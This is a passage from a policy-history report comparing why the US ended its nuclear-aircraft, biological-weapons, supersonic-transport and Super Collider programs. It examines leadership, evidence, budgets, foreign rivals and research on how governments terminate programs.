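Packard's memo supported research on making toxins chemically instead. The Joint Chiefs wanted the option to produce toxins by either method and stockpile them, even though Guhin reported that they thought only one toxin in the small American stockpile was worth developing.

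Nixon rejected both positions that month. He renounced toxin weapons regardless of how they were made, and limited military research on them to defense. The scope of his November order had depended on a scientific definition, and the people it affected had good reason to prefer the narrower reading. Under the February order, they could no longer avoid the ban by changing the production method. The loophole had existed for less than three months, probably too short a time for anyone to build a new program that used it.

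### Defensive research and the stockpile

Nixon left considerable room for defensive research. His order allowed work on offensive aspects of biological agents if it was "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required".

Officials had already struggled to separate defensive from offensive research on 30 October. Vannoy said that the United States would need offensive weapons to test its defenses, and agreed when Kissinger asked whether this made purely defensive research pointless. Vincent McRae of the White House science office thought that defensive work could leave out engineering development. Edward Proctor of the CIA said that it would not include preparations for mass production. Nutter thought the two kinds of work were hard to tell apart. McRae's and Proctor's distinctions were useful for the later stages of a weapons program, but early research could look much the same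 whatever its purpose.

The production plant was easier to deal with. The National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* noted before the meeting that if the United States kept a research base and the plant ready, it "could move quickly" to make offensive agents again. Spiers estimated that starting from scratch would take two to three years. Keeping the plant ready would have made the termination much easier to reverse.

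In 1970 officials moved to close off that possibility. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* suggested announcing that the Pine Bluff plant would have no further military role and that the government would not keep it in reserve for future programs. Guhin expected destruction of the biological agents to take about a year and proposed inviting international observers. DuBridge had also wanted to publicize the destruction so that other countries would believe the new policy was real.

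The Army and the Joint Chiefs asked to keep Fort Detrick at half capacity. Some of Laird's civilian officials wanted to give its biological laboratories to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which had asked for them, and move the defensive work elsewhere. In July 1970 Laird told Nixon that he planned to transfer the laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to that department and cut the research budget in half, to $10 million a year. Fort Detrick became a center for cancer research, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). Civilian use made it harder for the Army to get the laboratories back and gave another department a reason to support the change.

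In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. The director of central intelligence had received the November order, but Nixon had made only the defense secretary responsible for recommending how to dispose of the stocks, and had assigned the CIA to watch other countries' programs. Nixon also required annual reviews, and in July 1970 Guhin was still urging Kissinger to make sure they covered classified research.

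### Usefulness, publicity and the scientists

The best-documented reason for Nixon's decision is that the weapons had little military value. One weakness of this explanation is that officials argued, among other things, that biological weapons were unpredictable, yet Issues in Science and Technology describes the program as having just reached fruition. Better weapons might have answered some of the doubts about reliability, but they would still have taken time to cause disease, and the military would still have had no clear occasion to use them.

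Public image mattered at least as much to the timing. Laird and Kissinger both cited public concern when they asked for the review, and the staff listed political drawbacks for every option except defensive research. According to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff the day after the announcement, partly to say that Lyndon Johnson could not have done the same. Nixon thought this would give the "house liberals something to think about". He clearly enjoyed the credit, though neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

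Moral revulsion is less evident inside the government. At the 30 October meeting, Kissinger asked whether the United States would refrain from first use on moral grounds even if it could hide having done so. Spiers answered that he could see some circumstances for first use. The staff's summary for the meeting compared political disadvantages with military advantages and made no moral argument against biological weapons. Public revulsion probably had more influence, since it was one source of those political disadvantages.

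Arms control made the decision more attractive but did not start the process. Britain presented a draft treaty against biological warfare in Geneva on 26 August, nearly four months after Laird's request. Of the four options, only defensive research would have let the United States support the draft. The American ambassador to the United Nations also warned Kissinger that his delegation would have difficulty without a settled policy. Nixon endorsed the aims of the British draft. The draft led to the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, though the convention had no verification system.

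Scientists outside the government had good access to Kissinger. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of his, gave him studies on the risks and limited usefulness of biological weapons. The Nixon Foundation, which has an interest in promoting Nixon's reputation, says the two men got in touch after a chance meeting at an airport. In a letter dated 25 August (Meselson Archive, 1969), participants in an outside meeting urged Kissinger to allow thorough study and debate before the administration announced a position. The scientists' arguments gave officials a respectable technical case, but Laird had asked for the review without their prompting. Meselson had also encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare while Johnson was president, but Johnson left the program in place.

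Saving money was not a reason for Nixon's decision. The staff called biological weapons relatively inexpensive, and the planned saving of $10 million a year on research was trivial for the Defense Department.

Evidence about military usefulness helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons, and the best reason to think so is that he kept chemical weapons. The same officials reviewed both in the same months, and chemical weapons had caused more of the public anger, but his advisers thought they had a military use. He would probably have kept biological weapons too if the review had found a use for them. Evidence was not enough by itself, however, since unfavorable reviews had not turned him against the supersonic transport, which had far stronger defenders.

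Leadership also mattered, and Laird deserves much of the credit. He asked for the review about three months after taking office, stopped production during it and had his department formally oppose the Chiefs. Nixon then went further on toxins than the Pentagon had advised. Johnson had faced the petition and the dead sheep without ending the program, but he left office before the pressure peaked. Under similar pressure in 1969, another president whose defense secretary sided with the Chiefs could have accepted McIntyre's restrictions and kept the weapons.

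## How much foreign competition there was in each case

Nixon gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own, and the other three programs also had foreign competitors. Two of those competitors, the Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, flew in public. American officials knew so little about Soviet work on a nuclear aircraft that a magazine could report one was flying, although the Soviets had not built one.

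### The bomber that did not exist

On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. According to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*, an account from Canada's national science museums, the magazine gave the engines' thrust as 70,000 pounds and claimed that many observers from communist and other countries had seen the airplane. A newspaper report from the next day, in New Zealand's online archive Papers Past, adds the claim that the bomber could be ready to fire missiles at American cities within two years. Aviation Week's editor wrote that the United States was at least four years behind, and blamed the "technical timidity, penny-pinching, and lack of vision" of its leaders.

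The airplane in the magazine's drawing looked roughly like the M-50, a real Soviet bomber with ordinary jet engines. American intelligence had recently spotted it near Moscow and named it Bounder. Raymond Garthoff, who worked for the CIA at the time, later compared the story with the secret intelligence estimates. Garthoff (2016) reports in *Swallow and Caspian Sea* that even the ordinary Bounder did not fly until October 1959.

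Nobody publicly identified the source of the leak. Garthoff thinks most of the story was invented to win support for the American program. But about a month before the story appeared, General Electric staff had given Air Force and AEC officials a secret briefing that covered Soviet nuclear aircraft and showed a bomber similar to the one in the story. Someone who attended may have talked to the magazine. In that case, the magazine would have been repeating a contractor's claims instead of making up its own, but this would not explain where General Electric got them.

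French journalists were suspicious of the timing. According to Ingenium, Le Figaro pointed out on 2 December that Eisenhower had called two meetings that day to discuss military spending. Another French publication recalled that in February 1954 Aviation Week had shown blurry photographs of two Soviet bombers (which did not exist either) a few days before a debate on the budget for the American bomber force.

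The American program's defenders used the story at once. Representative Melvin Price, who chaired the Joint Committee's research subcommittee, said the country had to press ahead or again lose its technological lead. Senator Dennis Chávez, who oversaw defense appropriations, offered Eisenhower all the money he needed. In February a General Electric engineer told a meeting of aviation writers that the article was largely accurate. One of the engineer's colleagues sent Eisenhower a report of about 40 pages arguing that the president's staff had misinformed him, and gave it to Price when he got no answer.

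### Eisenhower's two answers

When reporters asked about the bomber on 10 December, Eisenhower (1958), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that there was "absolutely no intelligence, no reliable evidence of any kind" that the Soviets had flown one. He said he would discount the plane even if some evidence turned up, because American scientists thought they could probably get a nuclear-powered plane off the ground if that were the only goal, but there was "no usefulness that anyone could possibly see for such a plane".

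The Pentagon took the same view. Time reported that the Pentagon was ready to endure the propaganda if the Soviets flew first, even if they flew nonstop around the world. The engines would also be so hot that a bomber patrolling near enemy territory would be an easy target for heat-seeking missiles.

Eisenhower's first answer was correct, but it depended on intelligence that the government mostly lacked. In November 1957 the intelligence agencies had found no positive evidence of Soviet research on nuclear aircraft, yet they estimated that work on reactor components was probably under way. In December 1958 they thought the Soviets could fly a test airplane "within the next few years". The intelligence chiefs of the Navy and the Joint Staff thought this could happen in 1959, and the Air Force thought a prototype might already be flying. AEC chairman John McCone told Congress in July 1959 that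 any date for a Soviet flight was "purely a matter of conjecture".

The people making these guesses often had a stake in them. Garthoff found that the most consistent alarmists on the government's atomic intelligence committee came from the Air Force and the AEC, which ran the American program. He also found that the estimates followed doubts about the American airplane more closely than news of the Soviet one, with official belief in the Soviet program weakening as support for the American program did. He thinks this was partly because officials had been reluctant to undercut an argument for their own program while it lasted.

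### What the Soviets were doing

The Soviet Union did have a program, but it had not been a priority before the Americans flew a reactor aboard a converted B-36. Soviet intelligence learned that a flight in December 1955 had successfully tested the shielding and took it as a step toward a nuclear bomber, which encouraged Soviet scientists to work harder on their own bomber. Fear of a competitor helped sustain the programs in both countries.

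Soviet engineers put a reactor aboard a modified Tu-95 bomber, which they called the Swallow, and flew it in the summer of 1961, almost six years after the United States first flew one. Aviation Week had put the Soviets at least four years ahead. As in the American tests, ordinary engines powered the airplane. The flights convinced the Soviets that shielding the inside of the airplane was too hard. Long-range missiles had also weakened the case for any new bomber, and the Soviet leaders canceled the program in 1961.

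Both countries stopped in 1961 without an agreement. Kennedy's public announcement came first and may have made the Soviet decision easier by removing the competitor that had spurred the Soviet program. But Garthoff attributes that decision to the same technical problems and doubts about cost that had troubled the Americans. The Soviets kept their cancellation secret, and American intelligence did not suggest until July 1963 that the program might have ended.

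In November 1961 the Soviet defense minister and the head of military intelligence proposed spreading a false story that their country had flown a nuclear-powered aircraft. They wanted to base the story on the Bounder, the bomber that Aviation Week had misdescribed three years earlier. Garthoff found no sign that anyone carried out the plan. Still, the proposal shows how a government that has given up on a technology might try to keep another government spending on it with just a false story.

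The Soviet threat helped the American program survive for a while. According to Garthoff, the Air Force, the AEC and the Joint Committee blocked an initial National Security Council decision to cancel it in 1958, during the alarm that followed Sputnik. The threat did not save the program in 1961 because, even if the Soviets had been proven ahead, missiles would still have been better at any job the American airplane could do.

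### Two airliners already in the air

The supersonic transport's foreign competitors were public knowledge. The Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, and Concorde followed in March 1969. When the Senate refused to pay for the American prototypes in March 1971, both had been flying for two years, and Boeing had not finished building its first prototype.

Opponents could concede that Concorde existed and would enter service first. They could still answer the fear of lost sales by arguing that Concorde was a bad investment too, and that the United States should leave the losses to Britain and France.

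The argument was strong because Concorde had many of the American plane's problems. It made a sonic boom, its engines were loud, and it burned a lot of fuel for the roughly 100 passengers it could carry. American limits on booms and airport noise would also affect any foreign airplane serving the American market. The US government could not stop Britain and France from building Concorde, but it could make the plane much less useful to airlines.

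In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flights over the United States, which turned Nixon's promise about the SST into a rule for all civil aircraft. Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde that January, and other airlines dropped theirs. When Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, its only buyers were the state airlines of Britain and France, which together flew 14 of the planes. New York's airport authority kept Concorde out until late 1977, when the airlines won in court.

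The Soviet airliner, the Tu-144, did worse. One crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, and the plane carried passengers on a regular route for only about seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978. No American airline bought either plane. The Nixon administration had expected the country to lose $72 billion, but that estimate depended heavily on sales of foreign supersonic airliners that never took place.

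Concorde succeeded in some respects. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on it, although by then taxpayers had paid the development costs. When it retired in 2003, it was still the fastest way for a paying passenger to cross the Atlantic. A government that valued prestige highly enough might have considered that worth the money.

The commercial record supports the opponents, but they were somewhat lucky. Nobody in the 1971 debate could have counted on the steep rise in oil prices after 1973, which hurt an airplane that used so much fuel. Boeing's design would have carried far more passengers than Concorde, so it might have sold better. Still, Concorde's poor sales show that the United States lost little by letting others go first. Wallich, the economist who had wanted the country to proceed if Concorde proved viable, would have had no reason to restart the program.

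Airbus later took much of Boeing's market, but with subsonic jets. Its French partner had helped build Concorde, and some of Concorde's defenders credit the project with teaching European companies to work together. If they are right, Concorde had a benefit that both sides of the American debate missed. But an American SST would hardly have stopped European companies from learning to cooperate, and it might have taken engineers and money away from the jets Boeing needed to compete with Airbus.

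### A Soviet arsenal that Washington underestimated

Officials knew much less about Soviet biological weapons than about Soviet airliners. According to Wampler, all the agencies agreed in November 1969 that they needed better intelligence on other countries' chemical and biological weapons. This agreement appeared in the same report that set out Nixon's options, so he knew when he decided that the information about the Soviet Union was poor.

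The Joint Chiefs cited this uncertainty as a reason to keep the weapons. Besides Vannoy's warning about an unmatched Soviet arsenal, they objected that nobody could verify a ban. A vaccine plant can look much like one that grows disease agents, and a country can hide a dangerous quantity of these agents in a small space.

People who doubted that a ban on biological weapons could be verified were right. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterward secretly expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and plants that was presented as civilian and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological warfare program of the Cold War.

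The convention gave other countries few means of responding to a violation. It had no inspectors, and a government that suspected a violation could take its complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Washington raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak with Moscow in 1980, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, later admitted that the Soviet Union had maintained an advanced offensive program throughout the Cold War, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*. The essay says the United States had "long known" this. American officials had strong suspicions by the 1980s, but the agencies' agreement in 1969 suggests they knew much less when Nixon made his choice.

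The convention remained weak after the Cold War. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush refused to sign a protocol that would have added monitoring. It doubted that the monitoring could verify compliance and worried that it would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. Similar problems had made the original ban hard to enforce, though this time the objections came from a government that had given up its own weapons.

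### Why Moscow doubted the renunciation

Nixon hoped publicity would make his decision credible, but many Soviet officials seem to have believed the renunciation was a hoax. Wampler gives several reasons for their suspicion. In 1964 a retired general who had headed the American program claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an attack on Western Europe. Nixon's order also left room for some offensive research, and the CIA kept a hidden stock that included 100 grams of anthrax.

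Wampler thinks revelations like these were probably an important motive for the Soviet program. They may have helped its defenders in Moscow, but they cannot have started it. Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons for decades, and the expansion after the convention began before the Church committee exposed the CIA's stock in 1975. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to proceed, such as the chance to gain a weapon the Americans had given up. At most, the stock gave them evidence for what they already believed or wanted to believe.

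Their mistake matters to anyone planning a halt. The United States gave up the production plant and destroyed the military stockpile, which was a greater sacrifice than making a statement. Yet a small quantity of material held by an agency that should not have had it made the entire decision look dishonest. A competitor that expects cheating will probably give more weight to one hidden stock than to several closed buildings.

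### Why Washington did not restart

The United States never resumed making biological weapons, even after it had good reason to think that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. At first, American officials were unsure about the violations, which delayed any response. By the time Yeltsin removed most of the doubt, the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States had less reason to fear an attack from Moscow.

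But officials who believed in the 1980s that Moscow was cheating did not restart the program. They accused Moscow openly and spent more on defensive research. By then the United States had ratified the convention, so resuming production would have meant violating it or withdrawing from it. It would also have meant rebuilding the program, because its plant and laboratories now had other uses.

The original argument that biological retaliation would come too late also still applied, because a larger Soviet arsenal did not make the American response any faster. A larger arsenal could make an attack worse, which gave the United States more reason to develop vaccines, detectors and treatments, as Nixon had allowed all along.

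The Soviet program was still a serious danger. An attack could have killed huge numbers of people, and Nixon's advisers might have worried more if they had known how the program would develop. The later record supports their narrower judgment that American biological weapons would have added little protection, although no war tested it.

### A friendly competitor in physics

By 1993 the Superconducting Super Collider no longer faced a serious Soviet competitor. The Soviet Union had started digging a 21-kilometer tunnel at Protvino, south of Moscow, for an accelerator that would bring protons to 3 TeV, compared with 20 TeV for each beam of the American machine. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia could not afford to finish it. The end of the Cold War, which Riordan emphasizes in explaining the cancellation, also reduced the political value of scientific prestige.

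The American collider had a real European competitor, though CERN had not yet committed to building it. CERN's physicists wanted to put a new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in a 27-kilometer tunnel that CERN had already dug near Geneva for another machine. Reusing the tunnel saved a great deal of money but limited the collision energy. They designed the accelerator for collisions at 14 TeV, about a third of what the American collider would have reached. CERN's member countries approved it in December 1994, more than a year after Congress canceled the American machine.

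American supporters had presented the collider as a way to regain leadership from Europe. That argument was harder to make to members of Congress worried about the deficit, because a European discovery would not threaten American security. European physicists would publish their results, and Americans could help produce them.

In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to the European project, about a quarter of what it had spent on its own collider before canceling it. More than a thousand American scientists eventually worked on the European experiments. In July 2012 CERN announced that the experiments had detected a new particle, which later measurements confirmed was a Higgs boson.

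The cancellation may have delayed the discovery by several years, since the American machine would have been ready around 2002 under Clinton's slower schedule. It would also have reached higher energies than the European machine ever has, and nobody knows what it might have found. The jobs, training and prestige of hosting the world's leading laboratory went to Europe. But the United States could still share in the main scientific result, which is rarely possible when a competitor wins an arms race.

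### Absent and discounted rivals

A foreign rival is absent if decision-makers do not believe it exists, and discounted if they believe it exists or may exist but judge that its success would do them little harm.

None of the four programs clearly lacked a foreign rival. The nuclear-powered aircraft comes closest, because American intelligence had never identified a specific Soviet program. The agencies believed one existed, but Eisenhower and the Pentagon gave it little weight and were willing to let the Soviets fly first. When Kennedy ended the American program, he gave no sign of thinking that a Soviet flight would change the airplane's value.

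Concorde and the Tu-144 are the clearest examples of discounted rivals, because senators knew both could fly when they voted. Nixon's advisers discounted Soviet biological weapons over the Joint Chiefs' objections, without knowing how extensive the program was or would become. The collider had almost no Soviet rival by 1993, and Congress discounted the European one.

Deciding that a rival's program does not matter is usually safer than assuming that the rival has no program, because it depends less on intelligence about the other country. Eisenhower could ask his own engineers whether a nuclear-powered bomber was useful, and Nixon could ask his own officers when they would use biological weapons. Their answers remained useful even when estimates of the Soviet programs were poor. If Nixon had stopped because he believed the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, evidence of the Soviet program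 would have removed his reason.

A government can make that judgment, though, only when the technology it is giving up has little value to it. None of the people who ordered the four halts believed that a foreign rival was about to gain something the United States badly needed. A government that sees AI competition that way, as many officials in Washington and Beijing do, would face a situation that did not arise in these four cases.

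## Budget, evidence and leadership compared

No single driver explains all four halts. The table sets out who ended each program, what they knew and who stood in the way.

| | Nuclear aircraft (1961) | Biological weapons (1969) | Supersonic transport (1971) | Super Collider (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | President Kennedy | President Nixon | Congress | Congress |
| President's position | Ended it | Ended it | Supported the program | Supported the program, but pressed little |
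| Money spent | About $1.04 billion | Around $20 million a year on research | Nearly $1 billion | More than $2 billion |
| Main evidence | First airplane would be worse than existing bombers | No clear military use | Sonic boom, noise, poor sales prospects, possible harm to the atmosphere | Rising cost estimates, missing foreign money |
| Constituency | Strong: Air Force, contractors, Joint Committee | Weak: mainly the Army | Strong: Boeing, labor, two powerful senators | Strong in Texas and the Senate, thin in the House |
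| Substitute | Missiles | Nuclear weapons, in part | Ordinary jets | None in the United States |
| Strongest driver | Leadership | Evidence | Evidence | Budget |

Leadership ranks first for the nuclear aircraft because Eisenhower's officials had the damaging findings for a year and a half without cancelling the program, and Kennedy cancelled it within ten weeks of taking office. This is the closest of the four rankings, since missiles mattered about as much. Evidence ranks first for biological weapons because the same review found a use for chemical weapons, and Nixon kept those. Evidence also ranks first for the supersonic transport (SST) because about ten or more senators changed sides in the year when experts took their case to the public. The budget ranks first for the collider because its leading opponents praised the science and objected to the price.

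### The space station and the collider

In June 1993 the House voted on two large, troubled science projects and kept the more expensive one. On 23 June it rejected, by 216 votes to 215, an amendment by Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat, to end NASA's space station. The next day it voted about two to one to end the collider. At least 65 of the members who voted against the collider had not voted against the station.

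Members who only wanted to save money should have cut the station and kept the collider. The station bill authorized $12.7 billion over seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funding for Space Station*. That is about $1.8 billion a year, nearly three times what Clinton had requested for the collider.

The deficit and the new members put both projects in danger. The station won by less than its supporters had expected, and lawmakers quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1993) blamed budget-cutting fervor and the arrival of more than 100 newcomers. But the House had already treated the two projects differently in 1992, before the newcomers arrived. It voted 232 to 181 to end the collider and 237 to 181 to keep the station, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). The Senate backed both that year by nearly the same margin, 63 to 34 for the station and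 62 to 32 for the collider.

The difference therefore lay in the House, where a project with jobs in few districts has few natural defenders. This fits AIP's explanation that the station supported more jobs in more places. A spokesman for the collider's laboratory similarly thought his project was large enough to attract attention but employed too few people to protect it.

The station and the collider differed in more than jobs. Congress had already appropriated about $9 billion for the station, against roughly $2 billion spent on the collider, and NASA had just redesigned the station to make it smaller. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, also telephoned members for eight hours before the House voted again on 28 June. The station won 220 to 196, although AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding* (1993) notes that absences at an unusual Monday session may have helped.

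Management reform helped the station more than the collider. Louis Stokes, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the station's appropriations subcommittee, supported the station on the condition that NASA change how it ran the project. AIP's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) quotes him as saying that the station deserved another chance. The Department of Energy also tried reform when it took construction of the collider away from the Universities Research Association, but AIP thought the dismissal added to members' doubts. A project with enough political support can present a change of managers as a fresh start.

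If one House vote had changed in 1993, the station would have looked like another program cancelled because of the deficit. It never came so close to termination again in the House votes of the following years. In June 1994 it survived by 278 to 155, although opponents complained that it had cost $11.4 billion with nothing under construction (Los Angeles Times, *Funding for Space Station Survives House Vote*, 1994). By 1998 the margin was 323 to 109, even though costs were still rising and Russia, by then a partner, was in financial trouble (Government Executive, *Space station survives House vote*, 1998).

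### How the European collider survived its overruns

The Large Hadron Collider also had a budget crisis. In September 2001, CERN's managers disclosed that it would cost 850 million Swiss francs more than the 2.6 billion they had allotted. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) traces the increase mainly to magnets, outside contractors and computing. CERN blamed the original budget, which had no reserve for unexpected costs. The CERN Council, through which the 20 member states govern the laboratory, had also cut its funds by 900 million francs when it gave the collider final approval in 1996.

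Council members were angry, and they reacted badly to a first request for a 4 percent increase in contributions. Ian Halliday, a British delegate, asked how CERN had got into this position without warning them. Yet the Council approved the contract for the magnets that had helped cause the overrun, as Physics World reported, and commissioned an outside review. Hermann Schunck, the Council's German vice president, said, "We are not in an SSC situation", referring to the American collider.

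The reviewers blamed the managers but expressed confidence in the machine. They also found that CERN had left staff salaries out of its cost calculations, an omission much like those GAO had criticized in Texas. According to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002), CERN dealt with the overrun by delaying the start to 2007, stretching payments to 2010 and cutting other research. It planned to shut two older accelerators for at least a year and move some of their engineers to the LHC. One CERN theorist said cutting so much research might be suicidal.

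Other European physicists thus paid much of the bill, whereas in the United States, physicists who feared having to pay for the collider had helped turn Congress against it. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb attribute much of the difference to the Council, which represents science ministries and usually decides by consensus. Researchers in other fields could have their objections heard there before the project went ahead. When costs rose, delegates argued about how to pay. The Council did not vote each year on whether to end the accelerator, and no national parliament could summon the accelerator's manager to testify under oath.

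This comparison is less tidy than the one with the space station, because CERN had an existing tunnel, an experienced staff and one respected project manager, Lyn Evans. The accelerator's estimated cost also rose less, from 2.8 billion francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, while the American estimate more than doubled. Good management might have saved the project under American rules too. But the Council's response to the 2001 crisis suggests that an overrun is less dangerous when no single government can end a project in its yearly budget. The same arrangement would also have made it harder to stop the accelerator for a good reason.

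### Same people, different decisions

Nixon's two decisions in the autumn of 1969 are a good test of leadership as an explanation. In September he continued the SST, and in November he renounced biological weapons. He had unfavorable expert reviews of both programs and the same science adviser, Lee DuBridge. If Nixon simply followed evidence, or simply ignored it, we would expect him to have treated the two programs alike.

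Nixon's willingness to act on bad reviews depended on the program. Ending the biological weapons program mainly upset the Army, while ending the airliner program would have upset Boeing, the unions and the transportation officials running it. Nixon may also have cared more about American prestige in aviation than in germ warfare.

Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons supports the same conclusion. They had caused most of the scandals and went through the same review, so publicity cannot explain why he kept them.

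The Senate reversed its position on the SST after the findings about it reached a large public audience, although the president was the same and the findings had mostly not changed. Findings about the nuclear aircraft had no comparable audience, because much of the evidence was secret and the reviewers reported to officials who wanted to continue. Fourteen reviews of the aircraft achieved less than a few months of open hearings on the SST did in 1970.

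New administrations tried to end the nuclear aircraft program in 1953 and again in 1961, but only the second halt lasted. A new president made a halt more likely both times. Whether it lasted depended on the substitute for the aircraft and on how thoroughly the administration dismantled the program.

### Low value, substitutes and weak defenders

Judging by these comparisons, budget, evidence and leadership may matter less than the kind of program. A government would probably find it easier to give up a program that has little value, has a substitute or lacks defenders.

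Low value fits three of the four cases well. The nuclear aircraft had no military task, the weapons had no clear use and the SST had no likely market, so all three were poor investments. It fits the collider badly, because hardly anyone in Congress disputed the collider's scientific value. Low value also explains little about when programs ended. The nuclear aircraft had been a doubtful weapon since at least 1953 and the SST a doubtful investment since 1963, yet both programs continued for another eight years.

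Substitutes have a similar record. Kennedy probably could not have ended the nuclear aircraft when he did without missiles. But ordinary jets were available throughout the SST program, and nuclear weapons could have replaced chemical weapons about as well as they could replace biological ones. A substitute helps only if the people who use the old system, or hope to use the new one, accept it.

Only biological weapons clearly had a weak constituency. The SST was canceled despite having some of the best-placed defenders in Washington. A constituency's strength relative to those of other programs explains more. The collider had fewer defenders in the House than the space station, and in 1969 biological weapons had far fewer defenders than the SST.

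The kind of program better explains which programs end, while budget, evidence and leadership better explain when they end. In 1993 Congress was looking for something to cut because of the deficit, and the collider's narrow base of support made it an easier choice than the space station. The two explanations overlap, because evidence is usually how people learn that a program has little value.

### What research on termination has found

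In the 1970s, political scientists began studying how governments end programs. Lambright and Sapolsky's *Terminating Federal Research and Development Programs* (1976) is the early work closest to these four cases. *The evolution of research on organizational termination* (Lim 2021) places it in a first generation of research that relied on case studies and offered advice on how to end programs. Later researchers turned to statistics on hundreds of agencies or programs, partly because a few American examples could not support general conclusions.

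#### Why programs last

DeLeon (1977) argues in *A theory of termination in the policy process* that terminations are rare partly because they are emotionally unpleasant and politically difficult. Lim describes how Judith Frantz applied DeLeon's six obstacles to termination to a federal center for patients with Hansen's disease, or leprosy, which stayed open long after science had removed the reason for confining them. Members of Congress were reluctant to face the evidence, the center had a strong coalition behind it, and many patients refused to leave. The center also changed its mission from treatment to research, an example of what DeLeon called "dynamic conservatism", in which an organization changes its purpose to survive.

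The nuclear aircraft program did the same. It had eight objectives in nine years, and each new one made criticism of the previous one out of date.

DeLeon proposed giving agencies a reason to end their own failing programs. *Obstacles to the Termination of Air Force Activities* (Hill, Glennan and Bodilly, 1986) examined the Air Force's budget process and the experience of large companies that had closed or sold major businesses. It suggested that the Air Force might keep more control over its missions by choosing for itself what to terminate. Laird similarly asked for a review of his own department's weapons. The Air Force never offered to cancel the nuclear aircraft, perhaps because another agency was paying half the cost.

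#### Tight budgets

In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis challenge the idea that deficits get programs cancelled. They modeled a politician who learns about an agency mainly from occasional bad news. Because ending the agency is expensive and hard to undo, the politician does better to wait for more news unless the expected gain from replacing the agency exceeds both the cost of closing it and the value of waiting. The model predicts that new agencies are fairly safe, become more vulnerable as politicians learn about them, and then grow safer again.

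They tested this on federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The risk of termination peaked about five years after an agency's creation. The risk was lower when deficits were high and when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. They argue that deficits reduce the risk because closing an agency costs money immediately, for severance pay, transferred duties and concessions to its supporters, while any savings come later. Shutting down the collider cost as much as another year of construction, and Congress paid for it even though the deficit was high.

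Weapons programs show the opposite pattern. McNicol, Burns and Wu (2015), in *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process*, studied 278 major American defense programs that entered full development between 1970 and 2007. The government had cancelled 53 of them by 2012, 33 in the 12 years when defense funding was falling sharply and 20 in the other 31 years. The yearly rate of cancellation was therefore about four times as high when funding was falling sharply.

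Both findings can be right, because a federal deficit is different from a cut in one department's budget. In the early 1980s, the government ran large deficits while defense spending rose. When the Pentagon's own funding falls, officials have to cut something. An agency also has legal duties that someone must take over, whereas a cancelled weapon may need no replacement. The collider was closer to a weapons program in this respect, since no law required anyone to do its research. The nuclear aircraft is an exception to the defense pattern, because Kennedy ended it while raising the defense budget.

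McNicol and colleagues also examined how well cost growth predicts cancellation. They could estimate cost growth for 176 programs, of which 50 had become at least 50 percent more expensive. The government cancelled ten of those 50, or 20 percent, compared with about 12 percent of the programs with less cost growth. The sample was too small to show that the groups differed. Cost data were missing for 28 of the cancelled programs, but even if all 28 had overrun by at least 50 percent, slightly more than half of the programs with such overruns would have survived. This supports Thomas Kirk's view that the collider was not cancelled because of its price alone.

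#### Evidence and politics

The president's budget request and changes in party control of Congress affected which federal programs ended, but routine performance ratings seem to have had little effect, according to Kasdin and McCann's *What drives program terminations for the federal government?* (2022). The paper draws on a survey of budget officials and congressional staff, budget data, and scores from a White House system for rating federal programs. The ratings may have had little effect partly because a score in a budget document rarely gets the kind of public attention that the findings about the SST got in 1970.

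William Howell and Christopher Berry studied all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003 and also found that politics mattered. Congress cut, changed or ended programs more often after control switched parties, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Program terminations also rose sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

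The four halts only partly fit this pattern. Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress in all four years, so none of the halts followed a change of party there. Three came in a new president's first year, but the new president in 1993 supported the collider. Congress ended the SST and the collider after presidents had requested money for them, which was unusual by Kasdin and McCann's findings.

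Ideology also mattered less than the research would suggest. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, identifies cost, inefficiency and political ideology as the three reasons governments give for ending programs, and thinks ideology usually matters most. But a Democrat and a Republican led the campaign against the collider, and economists as far apart politically as Friedman and Galbraith opposed the SST. Large technology projects may divide the parties less than social programs do because who benefits depends more on where the factories and laboratories are than on party.

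#### Escalating commitment

Psychologists study a related problem called escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to divide a company's research money between its divisions. When the chosen division did badly, students who had made the first investment themselves gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice. The students were playing a role with imaginary money, so the result may not fully apply to cabinet officers.

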